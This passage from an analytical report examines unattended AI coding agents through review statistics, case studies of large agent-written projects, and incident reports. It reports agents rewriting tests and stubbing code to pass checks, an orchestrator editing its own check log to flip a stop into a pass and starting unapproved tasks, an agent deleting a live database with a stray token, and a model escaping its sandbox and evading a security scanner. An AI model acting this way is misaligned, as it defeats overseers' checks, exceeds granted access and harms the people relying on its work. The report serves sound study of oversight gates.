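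In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Duma and colleagues put all other comments except commands to automated tools into one category, from detailed critiques to "thanks", so the data can't show how carefully anyone read the pull requests.

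*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations and counted formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had such a review. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Unread code may be concentrated among a few heavy users, which an average for all developers would hide.

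### When a person is supposed to approve

Human approval can also fail. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom audited the records of nine features they had built with Claude Code in seven projects, which included software, books and the paper itself. They had to approve each written plan before the next stage could start. An orchestrator agent assigned tasks to other agents. After each block of tasks, it compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared.

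The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and three from edits the users had requested or authorised along the way. It stopped work in only four of the 11 cases, and three of those stops were due to the synchronisation program. In another case, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict survived. The orchestrator could attempt this because it kept the log of its own checks.

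The human gate failed once in a more ordinary way, when the orchestrator asked the users whether to keep or replace the figures in a book chapter. Their reply was ambiguous, but the orchestrator took it as consent to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent pointed out that nobody had approved these tasks. The orchestrator edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking again. A gate that records consent to a specific version of the plan, as GitHub's approvals can for code, would have prevented this.

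Reviews could also go on too long. The instructions asked for one review of each document, but the surviving transcripts from three of the projects show that the orchestrator ordered 51 repeat reviews. Thirty of these followed a report that had found no fault serious enough to block the work, and they used half of the reviewer's tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for). Six of the 30 did report a blocking fault in the revised document. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* also cites a study of scientific software in which a loop with a limit of 30 rounds ran for 67, because the limit was stated in the prompt rather than enforced in code.

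Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs that it had largely written itself. The audit identifies how such failures happen, mostly from the records of an agent that had no permission system to stop it, but without a comparison group it can't show how often they happen elsewhere.

### What developers report in surveys

Surveys can reach companies that publish no data, but they rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. This supports the capacity argument, but it doesn't show that developers want to stop reading the code. Half said they required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 56% said they inspected the changed lines when reviewing agents' code. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written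 code in roughly the same way as others.

Much of the other survey evidence comes from companies with something to sell. *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a vice-president at Gearset, reports several results without giving sample sizes or the full wording of the questions. Gearset makes release tools for Salesforce software. In research by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, developers estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code. DX asked only about code that AI had written, which may explain why its average was lower, at about 30%.

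Sonar also found that 38% of developers thought AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's. The other 62% presumably thought it took the same effort or less, or weren't sure. ITPro reports, without naming the survey, that half of developers don't check AI-generated code because it takes longer to review. If the figure is accurate, a lot of AI-generated code goes unread, and no policy has approved it.

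In a GitLab survey, 84% of developers and technology buyers said that governing AI-generated code after it is created is the biggest challenge. GitLab sells a platform for managing software projects, including governance tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. "Governing" could also mean review, security, licensing or record-keeping, so the result isn't evidence for any particular kind of gate.

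Broader surveys mostly measure how many developers use AI. He and colleagues cite the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. They also cite a 2025 report by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which put adoption at 90%. A developer who asks a chatbot one question a day and another who merges 50 unread changes both count as daily users.

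In Gearset's own survey, trust in AI was 82% for building software but 58% for releasing it. The difference shows where people are cautious, but trust may rise because the checks have improved or because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. A team would need a record of what its agents did and what happened afterwards to tell which of these is true. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 41 of the 203 developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

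## Projects completed without a human reading the code

Four accounts from 2026 give more detail about how individual projects kept their code correct than averages over thousands of changes do. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), from February, describes a team of three at the security company StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team had agents write a whole product. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated a widely used JavaScript tool into the programming language Rust. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes the smallest project, a single change to a large program, for which Abenhaïm never read the new code.

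In the OpenAI and Bun projects, people did read some of the code, but nobody read all of it.

| | StrongDM's factory | OpenAI's internal product | Port of Bun | Editor extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build software that manages permissions | Build a new desktop app | Translate a program from Zig to Rust | Let an AI request continue after its panel closes |
| Size | Total unpublished; one released part has about 32,000 lines | About 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of Zig | 189 files in a program of 717,725 lines |
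| Staff | 3 | 3, later 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | Since July 2025 | 5 months | 11 days | 3 days |
| Cost of the models | Guideline of at least $1,000 per engineer per day | Roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a day | About $165,000 | $2,430 |
| Source of the right answer | User stories run against simulated services | Acceptance criteria and structural rules | The old program, its tests and the Rust compiler | A specification that the agent wrote |
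| Who could change the checks | Agents had no scenario files in their codebase in many cases | Agents wrote the tests, linters and CI settings | Agents worked in the repository that held the tests | The developer froze the specification; the agent wrote new tests |
| What people still did | Wrote specifications and scenarios | Set priorities, sampled merged code, approved releases | Watched the agents, read part of the code, merged it | Skimmed the specification, started each cycle, tried the result |
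| Later quality | No published figures | Hundreds of internal users, no defect figures | 19 known regressions, all fixed by July | No bug seen in about 30 sessions |

### Translating a program that already works

Bun runs JavaScript programs, includes tools for building and testing them, and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes had caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that translating it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other fixes, so he would never have attempted it.

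He asked the agents for a close translation instead of a redesign, so the old program's behavior was the correct result in almost every case. Bun's tests also happened to be in TypeScript, which neither version depends on, so the same tests could run on both. On Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust patterns. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. They translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents ran at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong.

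None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Once the program compiled, they worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the CI server, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The reviewers caught some faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, an agent passed a data channel to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory as soon as that block of code ended. The library would have used the freed memory, then tried to free it again. Rust's memory-safety guarantees are weaker where Rust code interacts with code in other languages, and Bun still contains a good deal of C and C++.

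The requirement that code compile was also easy to game. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions with errors with stubs, much like the placeholders Huntley complained about, and wrote long comments defending the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours. The tests also helped catch stubs, since a function that does nothing rarely returns the expected result.

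In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why anyone should trust this test suite with a million unreviewed lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old version. He is in a dispute with Sumner, but the question is a good one. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to detect where the new program behaved differently from the old one, while the compiler dealt with many of the memory faults that the tests had missed. But no test suite can detect a difference in behaviour that it doesn't cover, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions that got past the tests, the compiler and the reviewing agents.

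Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true), but Rust release builds leave out `debug_assert!` and any code inside it. One such assertion also added a file to the list that Bun's development server reloads after an edit, so reloading worked in the debug build but broke for some projects in the release build. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line could easily have missed this too.

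Another regression should have been easier to catch. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, so Bun could store only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the limit. A gate that searches for such comments would take almost no compute to run.

### Scenarios and simulated services

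StrongDM's team had no old version to compare its software with, because it was building a new product that manages people's permissions across several connected services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He asks how a team can prove that its software works when agents write both the code and the tests.

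McCarthy's team checks the agents' work with scenarios, which are user stories that cover a whole task from start to finish. In an invented example, a new employee asks for access to a spreadsheet, a manager approves, and the employee can open that spreadsheet and no others. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, as holdout checks, because agents had rewritten tests to match their code or passed them with tricks such as `return true`.

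Much of StrongDM's software contains AI itself, so two correct runs can differ. The team therefore has a model judge each run and calculates a satisfaction score:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

Scoring software by the share of runs that satisfy the user suits programs with variable output, but it counts every failure equally. If 9,900 of 10,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99%, whether the other 100 were slow responses or let a dismissed employee open confidential files. For security software, the team would also want gates that fail if certain failures, such as unauthorized access, happen even once. McCarthy doesn't publish a typical score or the score required for a release.

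The judge's mistakes also blur the score. Suppose it accepts 98% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. If *q* is the true share of good runs, the measured score is

0.98 × *q* + 0.30 × (1 − *q*)

When *q* falls from 95% to 85%, the score falls only from 94.6% to 87.8%. A judge that watches what software does should still do better than one that reads code for faults, just as Park and Choi's judge improved when it could see whether the website had succeeded.

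The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against working copies of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack and three Google services. It calls these copies the Digital Twin Universe. The real services would limit or charge for so many requests, and some failures would be dangerous to cause on a live system. Willison understood that agents made each copy largely from the service's public documentation. He quotes Jay Taylor, who created the copies, as saying that the goal was full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the packages developers use to connect to these services.

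Those libraries are a real oracle because StrongDM's agents didn't write them. But a library may use only part of a service, and it can work with a copy that has the wrong timing. If Okta takes a minute to withdraw a permission and the copy does it at once, the scenarios will never test what happens during that minute, however many are run. A team could reduce this risk by regularly running a small sample of the scenarios on the real services and comparing the results.

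Willison also questions the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room to improve its factory. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. The product would have to earn that much more, while a competitor with its own agents might copy a new feature in hours.

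### Rules about structure

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outside testers had access to it.

The team relied heavily on fitness functions. Each business area of the app has six layers, from basic data types up to the screen, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. It may use shared services such as login only through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these rules, and other linters limit file size and check naming and logging conventions. Lopopolo says most companies would put off such a strict architecture until they had hundreds of engineers, but agents need it early.

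The rules didn't stop agents from copying poor patterns that were already in the repository. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote down its preferences as short principles, such as using shared packages instead of writing the same helper twice. Agents now regularly scan the code for departures from these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small pull requests with fixes. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

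Problems in production also lead to new rules. In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network call with no timeout. He would have the agent fix that call and add to the documentation a requirement that every network call have a timeout. Reviewing agents can then look for the same mistake elsewhere.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that all these measures protect the internal quality of the code, and finds no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her first criticism is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo describes agents that start their own copy of the app, operate it, and record videos of a bug and its repair. They can also measure whether the app starts within 800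 milliseconds. But the agent usually chooses what to try and judges the result itself, so a misunderstanding of the request could go unnoticed. The team's own practice of turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria is the nearest thing to an oracle.

Lopopolo keeps the number of gates that can block a merge to a minimum. If a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the merge. He argues that waiting slows the team more than correcting mistakes later does, and concedes that this approach would be irresponsible if the team made fewer changes. The harm a fault can do seems to matter at least as much as the number of changes. A bug in an internal app may annoy a few colleagues until the next release, but a wrong refund or a leaked password is harder to put right.

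The reviewing agents are lenient too. At first, the agent writing the code gave in to every comment, and revisions to some pull requests never ended. The team told reviewers to favour merging and to raise only more serious problems, and it let the author postpone or reject comments. This stopped the endless revisions but made review a weaker gate.

### A specification in place of an oracle

Abenhaïm's program is a coding agent that runs as an extension for the code editor VS Code. A panel shows the model's answer as it arrives. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open until the answer was complete, and closing it ended the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the whole answer without repeats when the user reopened it. This is difficult because the panel has to start up and replay the earlier text while new text is still arriving.

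This behaviour was new to the program, so no existing test covered it. Abenhaïm described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, turned his request into a formal specification. He then ran 14 refinement cycles. In each one, a fresh session compared the specification with the source code, reported mistakes and rewrote the specification.

The cycles led to about 85 corrections, 25 of them estimated because some records were lost in a software migration. The planned change grew from 110 files to 160 as the agent found dependencies it had overlooked. The fourteenth cycle found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification. A mistake that might take a new paragraph to fix in the specification could require changes to dozens of files in finished code.

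The agent at first declined to write the code, saying that a partial change would leave the program broken. It proposed ten steps, Abenhaïm asked for three, and the writing took less than two and a half hours. Another session fixed the compiler errors and failing unit tests. Then 17 verification cycles compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two cycles in a row found nothing, then ran the program for the first time, and it worked as specified.

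The number of corrections did not fall steadily:

| Verification cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Abenhaïm's fifth cycle found only two problems, but 62 more corrections followed, so one nearly clean audit is weak evidence that the work is done. The paper doesn't sort the corrections by severity, so some may have been trivial. Others may have repaired damage from earlier corrections.

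The case for repeating an audit rests on chance. Suppose each audit has a 25% chance of finding a particular fault. If the audits are independent, the chance that all 17 miss it is

0.75^17 ≈ 0.75%

Repetition helps much less with gaps in the model's knowledge, such as the interest-rate bug that Claude missed in all five of Zietsman's runs.

Abenhaïm answers that the frozen document keeps the check independent, whoever does the checking. Freezing it stops the agent from changing the specification to suit the code. However, the same model wrote the specification, so if the model misunderstood the request, all 17 cycles would have enforced the misunderstanding. Abenhaïm only skimmed the document, which is 55 pages long in its final form.

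The request may have contained an oracle, since a reopened panel was supposed to look exactly like one that had never closed. A test could play the same recorded answer twice, leaving the panel open the first time and closing and reopening it at a random moment the second time, then compare the two displays. Any missing or repeated text would show up as a difference. Repeating this at 1,000 random moments would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears in 1 closing in 100. Abenhaïm describes no such test, but it would also have been a good gate for later changes.

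### What an oracle changes

With an oracle, a team can find many faults without working out the right answer again. The Bun agents could run a test, see that the new program returned the wrong value, and read the old code to find out why. The tests and old code also existed before the agents started, so one agent's misreading couldn't change both the program and the answer it had to match.

The other three projects had to create most of the answers they checked their code against as they went. StrongDM's people wrote down what users should be able to do, and the client libraries provided an outside check on the simulated services. OpenAI's linters could check that a new feature respected the layers, but not that it was the feature someone wanted. The large existing test suite for Abenhaïm's extension covered the old behaviour and found no regression, but whether the new behaviour was correct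 depended on the specification.

This makes the Bun port the strongest evidence that agents can do large amounts of work without a person reading every line, but also the hardest to apply to ordinary product work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* names three conditions for repeating it: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Few companies have a test suite with over a million checks. A team that wants to use agents this way might do best to build up its tests first, then start with translations and upgrades, where it can check the new code against the old version.

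### How much people still read

Lopopolo writes that at OpenAI "humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to." Agents do almost all the reviewing before a merge and often merge their own pull requests. People still look at some of the clean-up changes, most of which take under a minute to review.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review now happens after the merge, although the interview's title includes "0% human review". He compared his position to leading a group of 500 engineers, where he reads a representative sample to see what people are struggling with. A person also decides when to prepare a release, and the team requires a human-approved smoke test, a quick trial of the main functions, before anyone outside gets the new version. Under the strict definition used here, only the merges are unattended.

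The team probably gave up reading all the code because it would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day. The estimate assumes the careful pace mentioned earlier, 50 lines in ten minutes. The real figure would be higher, because the million lines don't include code that agents wrote and later deleted.

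Sumner did read some of the code. He went through the guides before the agents used them, and for most of the 11 days he watched the agents and read their output for problems. Before merging, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, and he read "a lot of the code" next to the original, though he doesn't say how much. At the same careful pace, someone reading day and night for 11 days would cover about 79,000 lines, or 8% of the roughly one million that the port added. Comparing a close translation with its original may go faster, but he can't have read most of the code.

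Abenhaïm applied the agent's changes without inspecting them. StrongDM also forbids code review, though Willison describes its engineers as "semi-monitoring" the systems that build the code. StrongDM says on its blog that people define what the system should do, the scenarios it has to handle and the constraints that matter. All four projects therefore still needed someone who knew what the product was for.

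### Whether agents could edit the checks

None of these projects used all the protections described earlier, such as an evaluator with its own identity and a fixed version of every gate. StrongDM came closest by keeping many scenarios separate from the code. At OpenAI, agents wrote the tests, linters, CI settings and repository management scripts. Lopopolo describes no restriction that would stop an agent from loosening any of these, so the release test may have been the only check that fully depended on a person.

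The Bun agents worked in the repository that held the test suite. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. Any team could copy this safeguard with little effort, ideally using a script that compares the list of tests before and after. An agent can also weaken a test by changing the expected result, which comparing test names won't reveal. Bun's repository is public, so outsiders can look for such edits.

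We can't tell from these accounts whether a team needs gates that its agents can't edit. The agents may rarely have tried to change a check, the authors may have corrected the changes they saw, or some changes may have gone unnoticed. StrongDM's experience with rewritten tests and the stubs in the Bun port suggest that it would be unwise to assume the first explanation.

### What happened afterwards

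Bun has the best record of use after completion. According to Sumner, Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June and started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. A month later, Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, the Rust version. Prisma, a database company, also launched a test service on the Rust version. By early July, Bun's team had completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and was constantly feeding random input to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). This had led to around 15 pull requests, which people review.

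Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are absent from the new one. In one test, which built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. The new version is 2 to 5% faster on his benchmarks. Kelley replies that Zig supports the optimisation Sumner credits for the speed, and that much of the reduction in file size came from separate engineering work. Sumner himself attributes part of the reduction to such work. Bun has clearly improved in some respects, but the comparison can't separate the effect of Rust from the effect of eight more weeks of work.

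Much less is known about StrongDM's factory. Its team released some of its tools, including a system of about 32,000 lines of code that stores agents' conversations, but did not release a count of defects or customers. Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, announced on 15 January that it would buy StrongDM, three weeks before McCarthy described the factory in public. In its 5 March notice that the purchase was complete, Delinea (2026) praises StrongDM's access controls and doesn't mention the factory.

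Delinea's later work with Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, includes "human-gated deployment" for software factories, in which a person must approve certain high-risk actions with a physical key. Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, evidently expects many buyers to want a person to approve releases. The product is for customers, so it doesn't show that StrongDM's engineers gave up their own rule.

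OpenAI has published no defect rate for its product, and Lopopolo admits that nobody knows how the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years. Abenhaïm had used his changed extension in about 30 sessions without seeing a bug. With the formula used earlier for gates, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of sessions with a visible bug is about 12% (1 − 0.025^(1/30)). Timing faults are often rarer than that. A fault that appears in 1 session in 100 would have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of not appearing in any of the 30.

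Teams are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. Suppose 50 teams try a project like one of these and 10 succeed. If half the successful teams publish an account but only 5% of the others do, readers will see five successes and two failures. About 71% of the published accounts will report success, although only 20% of the attempts succeeded. Four accounts can show that such projects are possible, but not how often they succeed.

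The time savings are also self-reported estimates. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and Sumner compares 11 days with a year for three engineers. Nobody did either project by hand for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model, Lopopolo works for OpenAI, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent he tested. These interests make outside checks more valuable. Bun is the easiest to check because anyone can read its code and run its tests. Abenhaïm has published over 1,500 pages of session logs and a downloadable version of his extension, but not its source code. He suggests that an independent operator repeat his method on a public codebase, which would let others examine both the process and the result.

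## Reported failures of agents working unattended

Bun's 19 known regressions were faults in merged code, and better gates might have caught several of them. In the best-documented failures of 2026, agents did most of the harm before there was a code change to review. None of these cases clearly involves an unattended loop in the strict sense, where software merges code that nobody has read. But the agents acted without a person approving each step, as they would in such a loop.

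### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. The volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, held the live database. To delete it, the agent needed a token (a password for programs), which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage.

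When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. The explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in Git, which records changes to code, so it didn't literally cover storage.

A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion. The agent never submitted a change, so a merge gate could not have stopped the deletion, and reading the agent's code would not have helped either.

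Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a token with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay for programs.

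The loss was temporary. Crane at first reported that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, but his customers had no record of the bookings, so he spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

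A 48-hour delay before deletions become final would have prevented most of this, but it works only if somebody notices in time. A deletion at 5 pm on a Friday would become final on Sunday, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens. PocketOS would have noticed at once, but a company might not miss an old archive for weeks. Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message. An unattended loop would then have to wait for a person, which seems acceptable because few tasks require deleting live data.

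Fortune (2025) reports a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin was testing it. The system was under a declared "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's permission to change live data, so it protected the data no better than Grazier's written rule against merging had protected Whelk's main branch. Crane makes the same point about Cursor's built-in instructions, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing".

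### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

At PocketOS, the agent used a permission that nobody had meant to give it. An agent may also look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access because the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Previous models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

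In one incident, an agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The agent followed the contest's instructions, got past its sandbox restrictions and opened a public pull request. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

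The contest had a kind of merge gate, since its organisers could have refused the pull request. That made no difference to OpenAI, because opening the pull request was enough to publish the result. The code was good, so a reviewer would not have found a fault by reading it.

In another incident, the model evaded a security scanner while trying to obtain other entrants' private solutions. OpenAI concludes that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

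OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. If nobody is there, the session presumably stays paused, so a false alarm delays the work but does no damage.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no counts. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran. The low severity rating makes sense if it describes the damage done, but the same command might work next time.

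OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would probably not know about any evasions that its monitor missed.

Agents can also cause harm while being tested. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

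### Outages at Amazon

The reports about Amazon are harder to interpret because the company disputes them. The first concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, which led to a 13-hour disruption. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval they would normally get.

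Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

Both accounts could be partly right, since the role may have had the wrong permissions and the agent may also have made a bad decision with them. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so the missing gate was probably a second person's approval. That person would have needed to see the agent's plan to delete the environment, because reading its code might not have revealed the plan.

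Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. According to Fortune (2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

The link to AI comes from an internal document. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an early version that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, and a later version that omitted the reference. CNBC also reported that a senior vice-president told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

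Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It published its two rebuttals on 20 February and 11 March (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*).

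If Amazon is right, an engineer acted on the tool's mistake in the March case, so it was not a failure of an unattended agent. A second reader would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Releasing the change to a small share of customers first could have limited the damage even if nobody knew that. The internal document suggests a wider problem, but the reports don't include the evidence behind it. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

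### Merge gates and limits on running agents

A merge gate controls which code enters the main branch, but not what an agent does with a password, a network connection or a live database while it works. An unattended loop therefore also needs limits on the running agent.

| | Merge gate | Limit on a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Code that an agent submits | Systems, data and commands that an agent can use |
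| When it applies | After the agent opens a pull request | From the moment the agent starts |
| Example at the online shop | Block refund code that rounds wrongly | Refuse a request to delete customer records |
| Repair if it fails | Undo the change, then correct any wrong refunds | Restore the data, if a separate backup exists |

Suppose the shop's agent is adding partial refunds again. It needs the code, the visible tests and a database of invented customers. It doesn't need the live database or the payment provider's password, so neither should be on its machine. Its credentials can expire when the task ends, and its network access can be limited to the repository and the site that supplies code libraries. A spending limit enforced by software would also help, and would have cut short the 51 repeat reviews that Abdo and Brom's orchestrator ordered.

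OpenAI adopted some limits of this type in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time rather than for one task).

A team that gives an agent a safer connection also has to remove any powerful tokens the agent could find on the machine. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue". But by his own account, the agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's existing protections by calling an older interface directly. Any agent that can run commands could do the same if it found such a token.

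It's tempting to rely on destructive actions being rare. Suppose a company's agents run 2,000 commands a day and only one command in a million would destroy something important. Over a year of 730,000 commands, the chance of at least one such command is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^730,000 ≈ 52%

With limited permissions, the server would refuse most of these commands, and a separate backup would reduce the loss from the rest.

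Merge gates are still needed when the agent's access is limited, because merged code often runs with more permissions than the agent that wrote it. The shop's agent might have no access to the live database but still write a migration, a script that changes the database's structure during a release. If the script removes a column that looks unused, every test on invented customers may pass. The release server then runs the script with its own permissions and deletes real data. Reading the code could prevent the harm in this case, since the deletion may be a single line. A gate could also search migrations for commands that delete data and send those migrations to a person.

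### Why these reports give no failure rate

Incident reports don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate how often agents fail. Counting articles would also exaggerate the number of failures, because several can cover the same incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, links to several articles in its entry for the PocketOS deletion. Some of their headlines still say that the agent destroyed the backups, which Railway later restored.

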